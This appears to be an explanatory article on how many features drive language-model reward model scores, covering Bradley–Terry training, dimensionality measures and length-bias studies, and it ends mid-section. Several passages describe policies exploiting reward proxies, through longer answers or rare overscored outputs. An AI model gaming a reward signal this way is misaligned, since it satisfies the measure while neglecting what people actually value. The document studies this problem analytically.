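# How many features drive the scores of language-model reward models

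## Reward models and the question of how many features they use

A reward model is a language model with an output head that assigns a single numerical score to a prompt and answer. Developers train it on human comparisons so that it gives a higher score to whichever of two answers to the same prompt people tend to prefer. They then use the scores to train another language model, usually a chatbot, or to pick among its answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It exists because almost anybody can say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

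A person comparing two answers may consider many things, including whether each one is accurate, addresses the question, is rude, or is too long. It is not obvious how many of these considerations a reward model's single score reflects.

### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are a good example of the procedure, which is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). Contractors first wrote demonstration answers, and the developers fine-tuned a language model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking gave a set of preference pairs (36 for nine answers). A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one that the rater chose and one that the rater rejected. The developers fitted a reward model to these pairs, then trained the language model to produce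 answers that score well.

The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, used it to learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, and they compared it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. The assumption is that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

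P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that raters choose A is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 5 gives 99%.

In training, the developers work in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable, which is called maximising the likelihood. For each pair they compute a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If A scores 1 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training then raises the score of the chosen response relative to the other, with a larger adjustment when the model had given that choice a lower probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this method as logistic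 regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, as Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues had to shift theirs so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also simplifies how people choose. When the gap between two scores is large, it predicts that raters will almost always choose the higher-scoring answer, but real raters sometimes make mistakes even when one answer is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues added a constant error rate for that reason.

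### Thousands of numbers in, one number out

A language model turns the text it processes into long vectors of numbers. Ordinarily a last layer converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. To make a reward model, developers take that layer off and put a linear head in its place:

r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and φ(x,y) is the vector the network computes at the last token, after processing the whole text. The head, w, is a list of weights, one for each entry of φ. The dot means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the products. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of two reward models that Nadaf (2026) examines in *reward-lens*, φ has 4,096 entries. The eight downloadable reward models in *HARVE*, by Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), have vectors with 1,024 to 6,144 entries.

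Most of the measurements concern the standard design, a linear head with a single output, but there are variants. Nadaf's other model, ArmoRM, has a head with 19 objectives and a gating mechanism that weights them according to the prompt. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, contrast the linear head with an implicit reward model, which has no head. Its score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained language model to its probability under a reference model.

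A single direction in φ, the direction of w, carries all of the score. Because φ has 4,096 entries, it can change in 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w without changing the score. But one direction can blend dozens of attributes, where an attribute is any property of an answer that can vary and that someone can measure, such as length, correctness or politeness. An exam mark is also a single number. It may add up forty questions, or it may depend on one question that half the class missed, and nobody can tell which from the mark alone.

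We also can't infer from the size of φ how many features drive the scores. A network could fill thousands of entries and still produce scores that can be predicted almost exactly from word count alone.

Nobody can tell from w how many attributes of the text affect the score. Nadaf stresses that the head is linear but the network that produces φ is not, so a component's contribution to the sum is a different quantity from the change in the score when someone alters that component. Researchers have to identify the attributes indirectly, by scoring large numbers of answers, editing answers, or decomposing the internal vectors. Their count depends on the measure they use and on the answers they score.

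### Two explanations for a low count

If a few attributes account for most of the variation in a reward model's scores, this could have two quite different causes.

Perhaps raters care about many attributes, but the data or the training failed to convey them to the reward model. This explanation can be called failed transmission. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to weigh the intent behind the prompt, truthfulness and possible harm. The contractors also filled in a form with a dozen entries, from overall quality on a seven-point scale to whether the answer made things up. The reward model's loss function uses only the ranking of the answers and none of those entries. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the resulting label as ambiguous, because it records which answer won but not which attributes decided the choice or how much each one counted.

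A reward model then has to learn the reasons behind the choices from patterns across many pairs, which works only if the pairs distinguish one possible reason from another. In an extreme case, the chosen answer in every pair is both more accurate and longer, so a score that rises with accuracy and a score that counts words both order every pair correctly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a feature of no real value can be indistinguishable from one that matters. Failed transmission also includes training faults, such as using a network too weak to tell a sound argument from a hollow one, even when the pairs clearly favor sound arguments.

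Another possible explanation, which we can call narrow choices, is that the raters' choices depend on few attributes and the reward model has learned them faithfully. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that people make preference judgements under time pressure and with room for ambiguity, and that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that the crowdworkers they had hired to compare models had only simple instructions and an implicit incentive to finish quickly. A rater in a hurry may well choose between two answers about tax law based on which looks more thorough.

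Raters may care about more features than their choices reflect. The same rater, with an hour to spare and a reference book, might care a great deal about the tax law. But the comparison data contain only what the rater chose in the time available, and a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would still have a low feature count. Some datasets don't use raters like this. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets. In one, the preferences come from upvotes on a question-and-answer site, and in another, an automatic procedure generates them.

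The two explanations predict different things about the human choices. If transmission failed, analysis of those choices should reveal attributes that the scores miss, and better pairs or a different training objective should recover some of them. If the choices were narrow, the human data should look about as simple as the scores, and no improvement in the fitting will help. Developers would have to ask the raters different questions, give them more time, or find other raters. Both explanations could also be partly right, in proportions that vary between datasets.

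### Why an ignored attribute is unprotected

A low feature count could do harm mainly because developers use the score to choose among answers, not just to describe them. In the simplest method, the language model generates several answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) applies this method. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the policy (the language model being trained) so that high-scoring answers become more probable. They usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

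If a reward model's score ignores an attribute, optimizing for that score does nothing to preserve the attribute. For example, if the score rewards polish but ignores accuracy, a change that makes answers slightly more polished and slightly less accurate will raise the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise this as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The machine maximises a proxy that rises with only some of the attributes and omits the rest. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in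 the proxy. This would raise the proxy further, so the process could not have settled.

The four attributes in the running example, a content feed, are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two attributes can't fall below zero. Maximizing the proxy then sets revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero. This raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers utility from 20 to 14.1.

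The theorem probably carries over to chatbots only in part, because it assumes scarcity and optimisation that runs to its end. A chatbot's answer can often be both longer and accurate, and the drift penalty stops the policy well short of any extreme. An attribute that the reward model omits is unprotected, but it may survive simply because nothing is gained by giving it up. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and finds conditions under which even a proxy that includes every attribute people care about can be catastrophic.

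### Length, format and confidence

Much of the research begins with surface features, which are attributes of an answer that can be identified without judging its content, such as word count, bold text and hedging words. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses a program to compute a list of them for every answer, including the number of characters and the number of words in capitals. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks.

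Studies often return to three of these features: length, formatting and expressed confidence. This is partly because they are convenient to study. A program can count characters, list markers and words like "perhaps" in a million answers, and the counts are hard to dispute. Researchers can also vary these features while keeping the content roughly the same. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematics questions to study length because an answer can be cut to a bare minimum or padded freely and still be correct.

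Length, lists and confident wording can each be related to quality. A longer answer may contain more information, a list can make instructions easier to follow, and a person who knows the subject has less reason to hedge. Singhal and colleagues ask how far length is a meaningful feature and how far it is a spurious correlation. The same question applies to lists and confident wording.

For this reason, a careful definition of bias has to hold something fixed. *One Bias After Another* allows length to affect scores in general, but requires that it make no difference once the correctness of the answer is held constant. Lamparth and colleagues generalise this idea by calling a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it, given the prompt and all the other features under study. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can observe the true reward and the result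 depends on which other features are included. They concede that the definition may class length as relevant merely because length correlates with quality in the data.

Confidence is only partly a superficial feature. A program can count hedges, but judging whether the confidence was warranted requires knowing the right answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) accordingly defines a confidence preference as a preference for assertive language even where the assertiveness does not reflect correctness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) alongside length and list formatting, and some of these features are even less superficial. A simple count cannot detect sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees too much depends on what the user said and whether the user was right.

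## Ways to measure effective dimensionality

The effective dimensionality of a reward model is the number of independent attributes or directions needed to reproduce most of the variation in its scores. This number depends on how researchers define "independent" and "most", and they measure it in four main ways. They regress the scores on a list of named attributes, count the directions along which the data vary, count the learned features needed to match the full model's predictions, or edit answers and count the kinds of edit that change the score.

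### Variance explained by named attributes

Suppose a researcher writes down a few attributes, such as length, number of list items and number of hedging words, and measures them in several thousand answers that a reward model has scored. A linear regression then predicts the score from the attributes. The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors) / (variance of the scores)

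An R² of 0.7 means the attributes reproduce 70% of the variation in the scores. The other 30% may come from attributes missing from the list, or from listed attributes whose effects a linear formula can't express, such as a bonus for lists that applies only to how-to questions. A high R² from three attributes is therefore good evidence that three are enough to predict the scores of those answers. A low R² is much weaker evidence of complexity, because the scores might depend on a single attribute missing from the list.

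The R² of the whole list is well defined, but there is no unique way to divide it among correlated attributes. For example, suppose the score is the sum of two attributes, length and accuracy, each scaled to have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The variance of the score is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. Length alone explains 90% of it (1.8² / 3.6), accuracy alone also explains 90%, and the two together explain 100%. Whichever attribute enters the regression first therefore gets credit for 90%, and the other gets the remaining 10%.

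*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses regression to test four possible explanations for why some reward models score text more alike than others: the underlying language model, the developer, the number of parameters and the rank on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. When the regression includes all four, benchmark rank accounts for almost all the variance that the other three predicted without it.

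One remedy is Shapley averaging, a method from cooperative game theory. The researcher adds the attributes in every possible order, records how much R² rises when each one enters, and averages the increases for each attribute. Length and accuracy can enter in two orders, and averaging over both gives each a 50% share. Five attributes have 120 orders. The shares add up to the total R² and don't depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

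However, they don't show which attributes the reward model uses. Suppose instead that the score equals length. Length alone explains 100% of the variance in the score, and accuracy alone explains 64%, because accurate answers tend to be long. Shapley averaging gives length 68% of the credit and accuracy 32%, even though accuracy has no effect on the score.

### Counting directions

Researchers can use principal component analysis (PCA) without a list of causes. PCA treats each answer as a point, with one coordinate for each attribute or for each entry of the vector φ that the reward model computes. It finds the direction in which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance along each of these directions, called components, is its eigenvalue, λ. Researchers can count how many components it takes to reach a set share of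 the total variance, often 90%.

The participation ratio gives a count without a cut-off:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

The participation ratio equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d if the variance is the same in all d directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies it to text embeddings and credits it to Bell and Dean (1970) and Gao and colleagues (2017). *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the same formula to a network's hidden activations and a slightly different form of it to the network's weights.

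For example, five attributes of an answer might be length, detail, list formatting, technical vocabulary and confident wording, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. The first component is an equal blend of all five, roughly "how elaborate the answer is", and has eigenvalue 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The other four components each have eigenvalue 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The participation ratio is 5² / (4.2² + 4 × 0.2²) = 25 / 17.8 = 1.4, because the five attributes vary almost as one across these answers.

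If the correlation is 0.2 instead, the eigenvalues are 1.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The participation ratio rises to 25 / 5.8 = 4.3.

A related measure, the effective rank, replaces the squares with an entropy. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) computes it as exp(−Σ p log p), where p is each direction's share of the variance. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) uses the same formula with shares of the singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The table applies each rule to the five attributes.

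| Measure | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Effective rank, from shares of variance | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Effective rank, from shares of singular values | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Components needed for 80% of variance | 1 | 4 |
| Components needed for 90% of variance | 3 | 5 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the same data can have an effective dimensionality from 1 to 3.8, depending on the measure. Entropy gives more weight to small eigenvalues than squaring does, and taking the square roots of the eigenvalues before computing entropy gives the small ones even more weight. Two papers that both report an "effective rank" may therefore not have comparable numbers.

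Real descriptions of chatbot answers probably fall between the two columns. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model propose dimensions along which options differ in each of four domains. They gave each dimension an independence score, which is 1 if it is uncorrelated with the others and approaches 0 if the others make it redundant. The average score was between 0.84 and 0.90 for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 0.54 for chatbot answers, where the 15 dimensions included conciseness, structure, clarity and depth. By the same formula, the five attributes in the example would score 0.25 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.90 at a correlation of 0.2.

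### Answer variance and score variance

Every number in that table describes the answers and was calculated without a reward model. To find out what drives the scores, a researcher also needs the weights.

Write the score in terms of the principal components, with w_k as the weight that the reward model's linear head gives to component k. The components are uncorrelated, so their variances add without cross terms, and multiplying a component by w_k multiplies its variance by w_k². This gives

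variance of the score = w₁²λ₁ + w₂²λ₂ + … + w_d²λ_d

Component k contributes w_k²λ_k. A direction can matter because the answers vary a lot along it or because the reward model weights it heavily.

In the example of five attributes with correlation 0.8, a reward model might score answers by detail minus length. It would then give higher scores to answers with more detail than their length would suggest. Detail and length rise equally with the large first component, so that component cancels out of the score. The whole score lies along a direction with eigenvalue 0.2, which holds 0.2 / 5 = 4% of the variance in the answers. A researcher who ran PCA on the answers and kept only the first component, because it holds 84% of the variance, would discard all the variation that affects the score.

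Less extreme cases have the same problem. With a weight of 1 on the first component and 5 on one of the small ones, their contributions to the variance in the scores are 4.2 and 25 × 0.2 = 5, so the small component accounts for 54% of it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a dimension's variance is a poor guide to how well it predicts preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared their ten named dimensions with the top ten principal components, using 450 people's choices about moral dilemmas and 449 people's choices about films. The named dimensions held only 58% as much variance as the principal components for the dilemmas and 47% as much for the films, but they predicted held-out choices better for dilemmas and about equally well for films. Ten random directions did worse, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films, so the result wasn't just an effect of using fewer dimensions.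 The experiment used people's choices rather than a trained reward model's scores, but the arithmetic is the same. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, that in reward-model embeddings the best component for judging reasoning sometimes ranked below more than thirty others in variance.

The two kinds of variance are somewhat related. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports that the distance between answers in a reward model's hidden states correlates with the difference between their scores in every reward model tested, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Eurus-RM-7B. This is plausible, since training adjusts φ as well as the head and so tends to push apart answers that should get different scores. PCA on a reward model's own vectors is therefore probably a better guide to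 its scores than PCA on general-purpose text embeddings, but the correlation doesn't show how many directions produce the score.

One fix is to apply the participation ratio to the contributions w_k²λ_k. In the example with weights of 1 and 5, this gives 9.2² / (4.2² + 5²), or about 2. However, the result depends on the choice of axes. The score varies along a single direction, w, so if one axis lies along w, the count is always 1. PCA takes its axes from the data, but the data don't always determine them uniquely. The four small eigenvalues in the example are equal, so any set of perpendicular axes within their four-dimensional space is equally valid, and "detail minus length" may lie along one axis or be spread over all four. In real data, when eigenvalues are nearly equal, the axes depend largely on sampling noise.

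*Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) describes a variant of the participation ratio that uses the cross-covariance between two sets of measurements, which ignores directions found in only one set. If one set describes the answers and the other contains their reward scores, this would remove variation in the answers unrelated to reward. But if each answer has a single score, the cross-covariance has only one nonzero singular value, so the participation ratio is always 1. The method therefore needs several scores for each answer, such as ArmoRM's scores on 19 objectives.

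### Counting the features needed to match a full model

Another approach is to find the smallest number of features that predicts as well as the full model. Researchers often start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. They fit a simple predictor on one feature, then two, then more, and stop when its accuracy on held-out preference pairs matches the full model's. The same procedure works with human choices in place of reward scores.

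This count includes only directions that help predict the choice, however much other directions vary among the answers. It depends heavily on the tolerance for lost accuracy. Suppose the full model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, a predictor with five features reaches 68%, and one with twenty reaches 69.5%. The count is five if a gap of two points is acceptable and twenty if the limit is half a point. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error on an accuracy of 70% is about 1.4 points. Testing the models on the same pairs reduces the uncertainty in the comparison, but distinguishing five features from twenty will still be difficult in small studies.

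Matching accuracy is also a weaker condition than matching scores. Two reward models can rank the same 70% of pairs correctly but differ in how much higher they score the better answer, or in how they score answers that are rare in the test set. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the score, so these differences can change the resulting chatbot.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits a small set of reward directions for a whole population, together with weights for each user. On Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from many users, the base reward model has a held-out accuracy of 64.0%. The decomposition adds about 3 points however many directions it has, so a single direction shared by all users accounts for the entire gain. It works equally well for users outside the training data. With one direction, a competing method called LoRe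 scores 0.4 points below the base model, and it does worse as directions are added, apparently because they let it memorise the training data. The number of directions at which accuracy stops rising can therefore depend on how the predictor is fitted.

One direction can combine many attributes, so the result is stronger evidence that users weigh those attributes similarly than that they care about only one.

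The number of features in use can also vary from one answer to the next. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes a reward model for images and text that has 21 named dimensions and a gate that selects among them based on the instruction. The model's accuracy peaks when the gate selects three dimensions and declines as more are included. But the gate can select different sets of three for different instructions, so the model may still use all 21 overall.

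### Counting responses to edits

The measures so far all work with whatever variation the answers happen to contain. A counterfactual edit creates the variation, by rewriting an answer so as to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. The effect of attribute j is the average difference in score:

effect of j = average of r(x, y edited on j) − r(x, y)

The effective dimensionality is then the number of attributes whose effect is clearly different from zero.

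Edits can separate attributes that correlate. In the earlier example, the score equals length and ignores accuracy, but Shapley averaging gave accuracy 32% of the credit. If someone makes an answer more accurate and keeps its length fixed, that score doesn't change, so the edit count correctly leaves accuracy out. Edits also show directly whether a detail-minus-length score responds to each attribute, even though detail minus length varies little across the answers.

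It is hard to edit one attribute of an answer without changing others. Adding hedging words also makes an answer longer, and padding an answer without adding information makes it less dense, so a change in the score may come from a side effect. The number of attributes found to affect the score can't exceed the number tested, so it is more trustworthy as a lower bound than as a total. It also depends on how large an effect must be to count. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a change of 0.1 in the score moves a tied comparison only from 50% to 52.5%. With enough answers, an effect of 0.1 will be statistically significant, but counting it the same as an effect of 1 makes the reward model look more complicated than it is in practice.

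A feature can also affect individual scores even when its average effect is zero. If lists raise the scores of recipes by one point and lower the scores of condolence letters by one point, the effects cancel out over equal numbers of each.

Editing the prompt can also be useful. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) has a reward model rank sets of 4 to 32 candidate solutions to mathematics problems, then rank them again with parts of the input removed. Deleting the question changed the rankings less than any other removal tried. If a reward model's rankings change little without the question, it is relying mostly on properties of the solutions themselves, at least on that kind of problem, and its scores presumably depend little on whether a solution answers the question asked.

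### Every figure is relative to a set of answers

All four counts depend on which answers a researcher scores, so they can change even when the reward model stays the same. Suppose a score equals length (with variance 1) plus 3 points if the answer is polite, and that politeness and length are uncorrelated. If every answer in the test set is polite, politeness has no variance, and length explains 100% of the variance in scores. If half the answers are rude, politeness adds 3² × 0.25 = 2.25 to the variance, and length explains only 31% of it.

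A low share can thus mean that an attribute hardly varied. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward model that scores each step of a software agent on five dimensions. Dropping helpfulness reduced performance on a set of Android tasks by 6.9%, while dropping coherence reduced it by 0.8%. According to the paper, coherence mattered less because the agents' actions were usually coherent anyway. It might have looked far more important with a less competent agent.

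Editing the answers offers partial protection, since an edit can make a polite answer rude, but nothing in a test set of polite answers would suggest that edit.

The result also depends on whether the answers respond to the same prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues drew pairs of answers independently from their whole corpus, and their 15 dimensions of chatbot answers covered 6.2% of the variance in the embeddings. The best 15 principal components would have covered about 43%. Much of that extra variance presumably comes from topic, since an answer about sourdough differs from one about divorce law regardless of quality. Hamidieh and colleagues remove this variation by subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the quantities they use to predict them, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't affect which answer training favours. This is generally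 the better practice for reward models, and a study that skips it may count differences between prompts.

The hardest case is an answer that isn't in the sample. Hamidieh and colleagues predict the outcome of reinforcement learning on a new reward without running it, and they check the fit with a held-out R². They point out that a rare exploit, an unusual answer that the reward model scores far too highly, can dominate the prediction error, but it doesn't change the R² if the sample doesn't contain it. Optimisation searches for such answers. A reward model may therefore appear to depend on three attributes across 10,000 ordinary answers, then depend on a fourth once a policy has started to exploit the model.

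### No agreed figure for a trained reward model

A search of preprints for "effective rank" and "participation ratio" in reward models found no agreed figure for how many attributes or directions drive a trained text reward model's scores. Several papers report numbers that could be mistaken for such a figure.

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, measured the effective rank of the hidden states in a reward model for image editing. It was 46.86 when they trained the model only to rank images and 91.77 when they also trained it to write critiques. Accuracy on a benchmark of edited images rose from 79.2% to 85.1%. They interpret the higher rank as a sign that the model uses its dimensions more fully, whereas *Latent Thinking Optimization* interprets a high effective rank as a sign of noisy features. Effective rank doesn't show how many directions affect the score, because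 it measures how the hidden states vary and leaves out the weights the scoring head puts on them. For a version trained on plain captions, Yang and colleagues report a rank of 78.67 and an entropy of 4.10, but that entropy implies a rank of about 60. For each of the other two versions, the reported rank and entropy are consistent.

Hamidieh and colleagues computed the effective rank of the scores that ten public reward models gave to the same answers and got 8.00, close to the maximum of 10. They also found that the scores of nine of the models explained a median of 50% of the variance in the scores of the tenth. These results show that the models disagree substantially, but they don't measure how many attributes each model uses. Ten models that each measured one attribute, uncorrelated with the others, would have an effective rank of 10, while ten identical models that each used fifty attributes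 would have an effective rank of 1.

In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) studied reward models that steer a language model away from toxic text or towards a chosen sentiment, one token at a time. They arranged the scores in a matrix, with a row for each opening stretch of text and a column for each possible next token. The matrix's numerical rank tended to be lower than the model's 764 dimensions and far lower than the size of the vocabulary. Here too, rank can differ from the number of attributes. If each token has a fixed value regardless of context, the matrix has rank 1, however many reasons lie behind those values. But Troshin and colleagues also construct a simple rule about which first names may go with which surnames, and its matrix for n names has rank n, although a person would describe the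 rule as a single attribute, whether the full name is allowed.

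## Correlation and regression studies of reward scores

The simplest way to look for what drives a reward model's scores is to count the words in each answer and measure how closely the counts correlate with the scores. Singhal and colleagues did this in 2023 for reward models they had trained, so they knew which comparisons each model had learned from.

The study's three reward models all started from Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and each was trained on a different dataset. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions (19,600 examples). Stack contains answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the chosen one (100,000 pairs). In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies to a message, and an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" produced the rejected one (40,000 pairs). The answers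 average 169 tokens in WebGPT, 236 in Stack and 45 in RLCD.

### Correlation with length

For each prompt, they generated eight answers and calculated the correlation between token count and score, then averaged the correlations over prompts. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise in a straight line with length, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Comparing answers to the same prompt prevents differences in topic between prompts from affecting the correlation. Within each prompt, the square of the correlation is the R² of a linear regression of score on length alone.

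| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| R² from length alone | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Pairs the reward model ranks correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Pairs ranked correctly by always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
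| Win rate after training on a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Word count therefore explains 52% of the variation in the WebGPT model's scores, 45% for RLCD and 30% for Stack. Some of the remaining variation could still be due to length, for example if extra words stop raising the score after 200 tokens.

The accuracy figures show that none of the three models merely counts tokens. A token count would rank 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs correctly, while the trained model ranks 61.5% correctly. On RLCD the gap is 17 points, even though the RLCD model's scores correlate with length at 0.67. The accuracy comes from pairs in which one answer is deliberately unhelpful, which gives the model something besides length to detect. The correlation comes from sets of eight ordinary answers to one prompt, which probably differ much less in helpfulness, so length accounts for more of the variation in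 their scores.

WebGPT's comparisons have the weakest tilt towards longer answers, but its reward scores have the strongest correlation with length. Training therefore turned a mild preference in the comparisons into a strong one in the scores.

Singhal and colleagues trained a fourth reward model to recognise harmless answers, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. They suggest this is natural because short replies, such as refusals, are often harmless. So the correlation with length depends on what the training comparisons are about, and a strong positive one isn't a fixed property of reward models or even of this training method.

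### Length and the gain from reinforcement learning

Singhal and colleagues then used the three reward models to train chatbots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Average reward and average response length rose in every case. Length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To find out how much of the gain came from length, they sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. For example, if answers of 100 to 120 tokens averaged −0.40 before training and −0.38 after, the gain in that bucket is 0.02, regardless of how many other answers moved into longer buckets with higher rewards. The non-length gain is the average of these gains, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket.

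The non-length gain was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82 on WebGPT (about 2%), 0.25 out of 0.94 on RLCD (27%), and 0.48 out of 0.89 on Stack (53%).

The WebGPT figure is based on limited data, because training more than doubled the length of the answers and few buckets contained many answers from both before and after. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The non-length share was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. However, the 15% on WebGPT is a share of a total gain of only 0.20. Stack's higher share is also less encouraging than it looks, because its answers were already close to the length limit before training, which left little room to raise the reward by writing more.

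The shares of reward gain and the R² figures measure different things. Length explains about half the variation in the WebGPT scores, yet nearly all of the gain from training came with longer answers. Training raises a policy's reward in whatever way is easiest, and writing more is easy. A score can therefore depend on several attributes while training on it increases only one of them.

### A reward that only counts tokens

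In another experiment Singhal and colleagues discarded the learned reward model and trained the chatbot on a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and an answer half that length scores 0.5, regardless of its content.

Simulated annotators from AlpacaFarm, which run on OpenAI's language models, compared each trained chatbot with its starting model on 500 prompts. On WebGPT, the chatbot trained on the formula won 56% of its comparisons, and the one trained on the learned reward won 58%. The corresponding win rates were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so all three differences could be due to chance.

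Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that simulated annotators may favour long answers, in which case a reward for length would do well because the judges have the same bias. They partly tested this by sampling eight answers from the starting model and submitting the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the chatbot trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest of eight averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while the trained chatbot's answers averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. A preference for length among the judges can't explain either result. On Stack, it could explain the whole result, since the longest of eight won 57%.

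It is unclear what else improved on WebGPT and RLCD. When Singhal and colleagues removed the drift penalty, the formula produced much longer answers on those two datasets, but win rates of only 53% and 51%. They hypothesize that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, because the starting model would rarely produce it, so the chatbot has to lengthen its answers by adding detail.

The learned reward models' accuracy on the preference pairs shows that they had learned to reward more than length. The near-tie suggests only that whatever else they had learned didn't improve the chatbots in a way that these judges could detect.

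### Regression on nineteen labels

A study of length alone can't show whether the rest of the score comes from harmlessness, eloquence or something else. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) regressed reward scores on 19 features at once and called the coefficients feature imprints.

Their data were the 160,800 preference pairs that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 Turbo read each of the 321,600 conversations and filled in a form of mostly yes-or-no questions about the last reply, such as whether it was helpful, eloquent or a refusal, or whether it broke someone's privacy. Revel and colleagues call helpfulness and harmlessness target features, because the dataset exists to teach them. They call the other 17 spoiler features, meaning attributes that a reward model might learn by accident. They then fitted

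score = baseline for the pair + Σ β_j × (1 if the reply has feature j, 0 if not) + error

Each β_j is the number of points feature j adds when the other labels stay the same. The separate baseline for each pair accounts for everything the two conversations share, which is most of their text.

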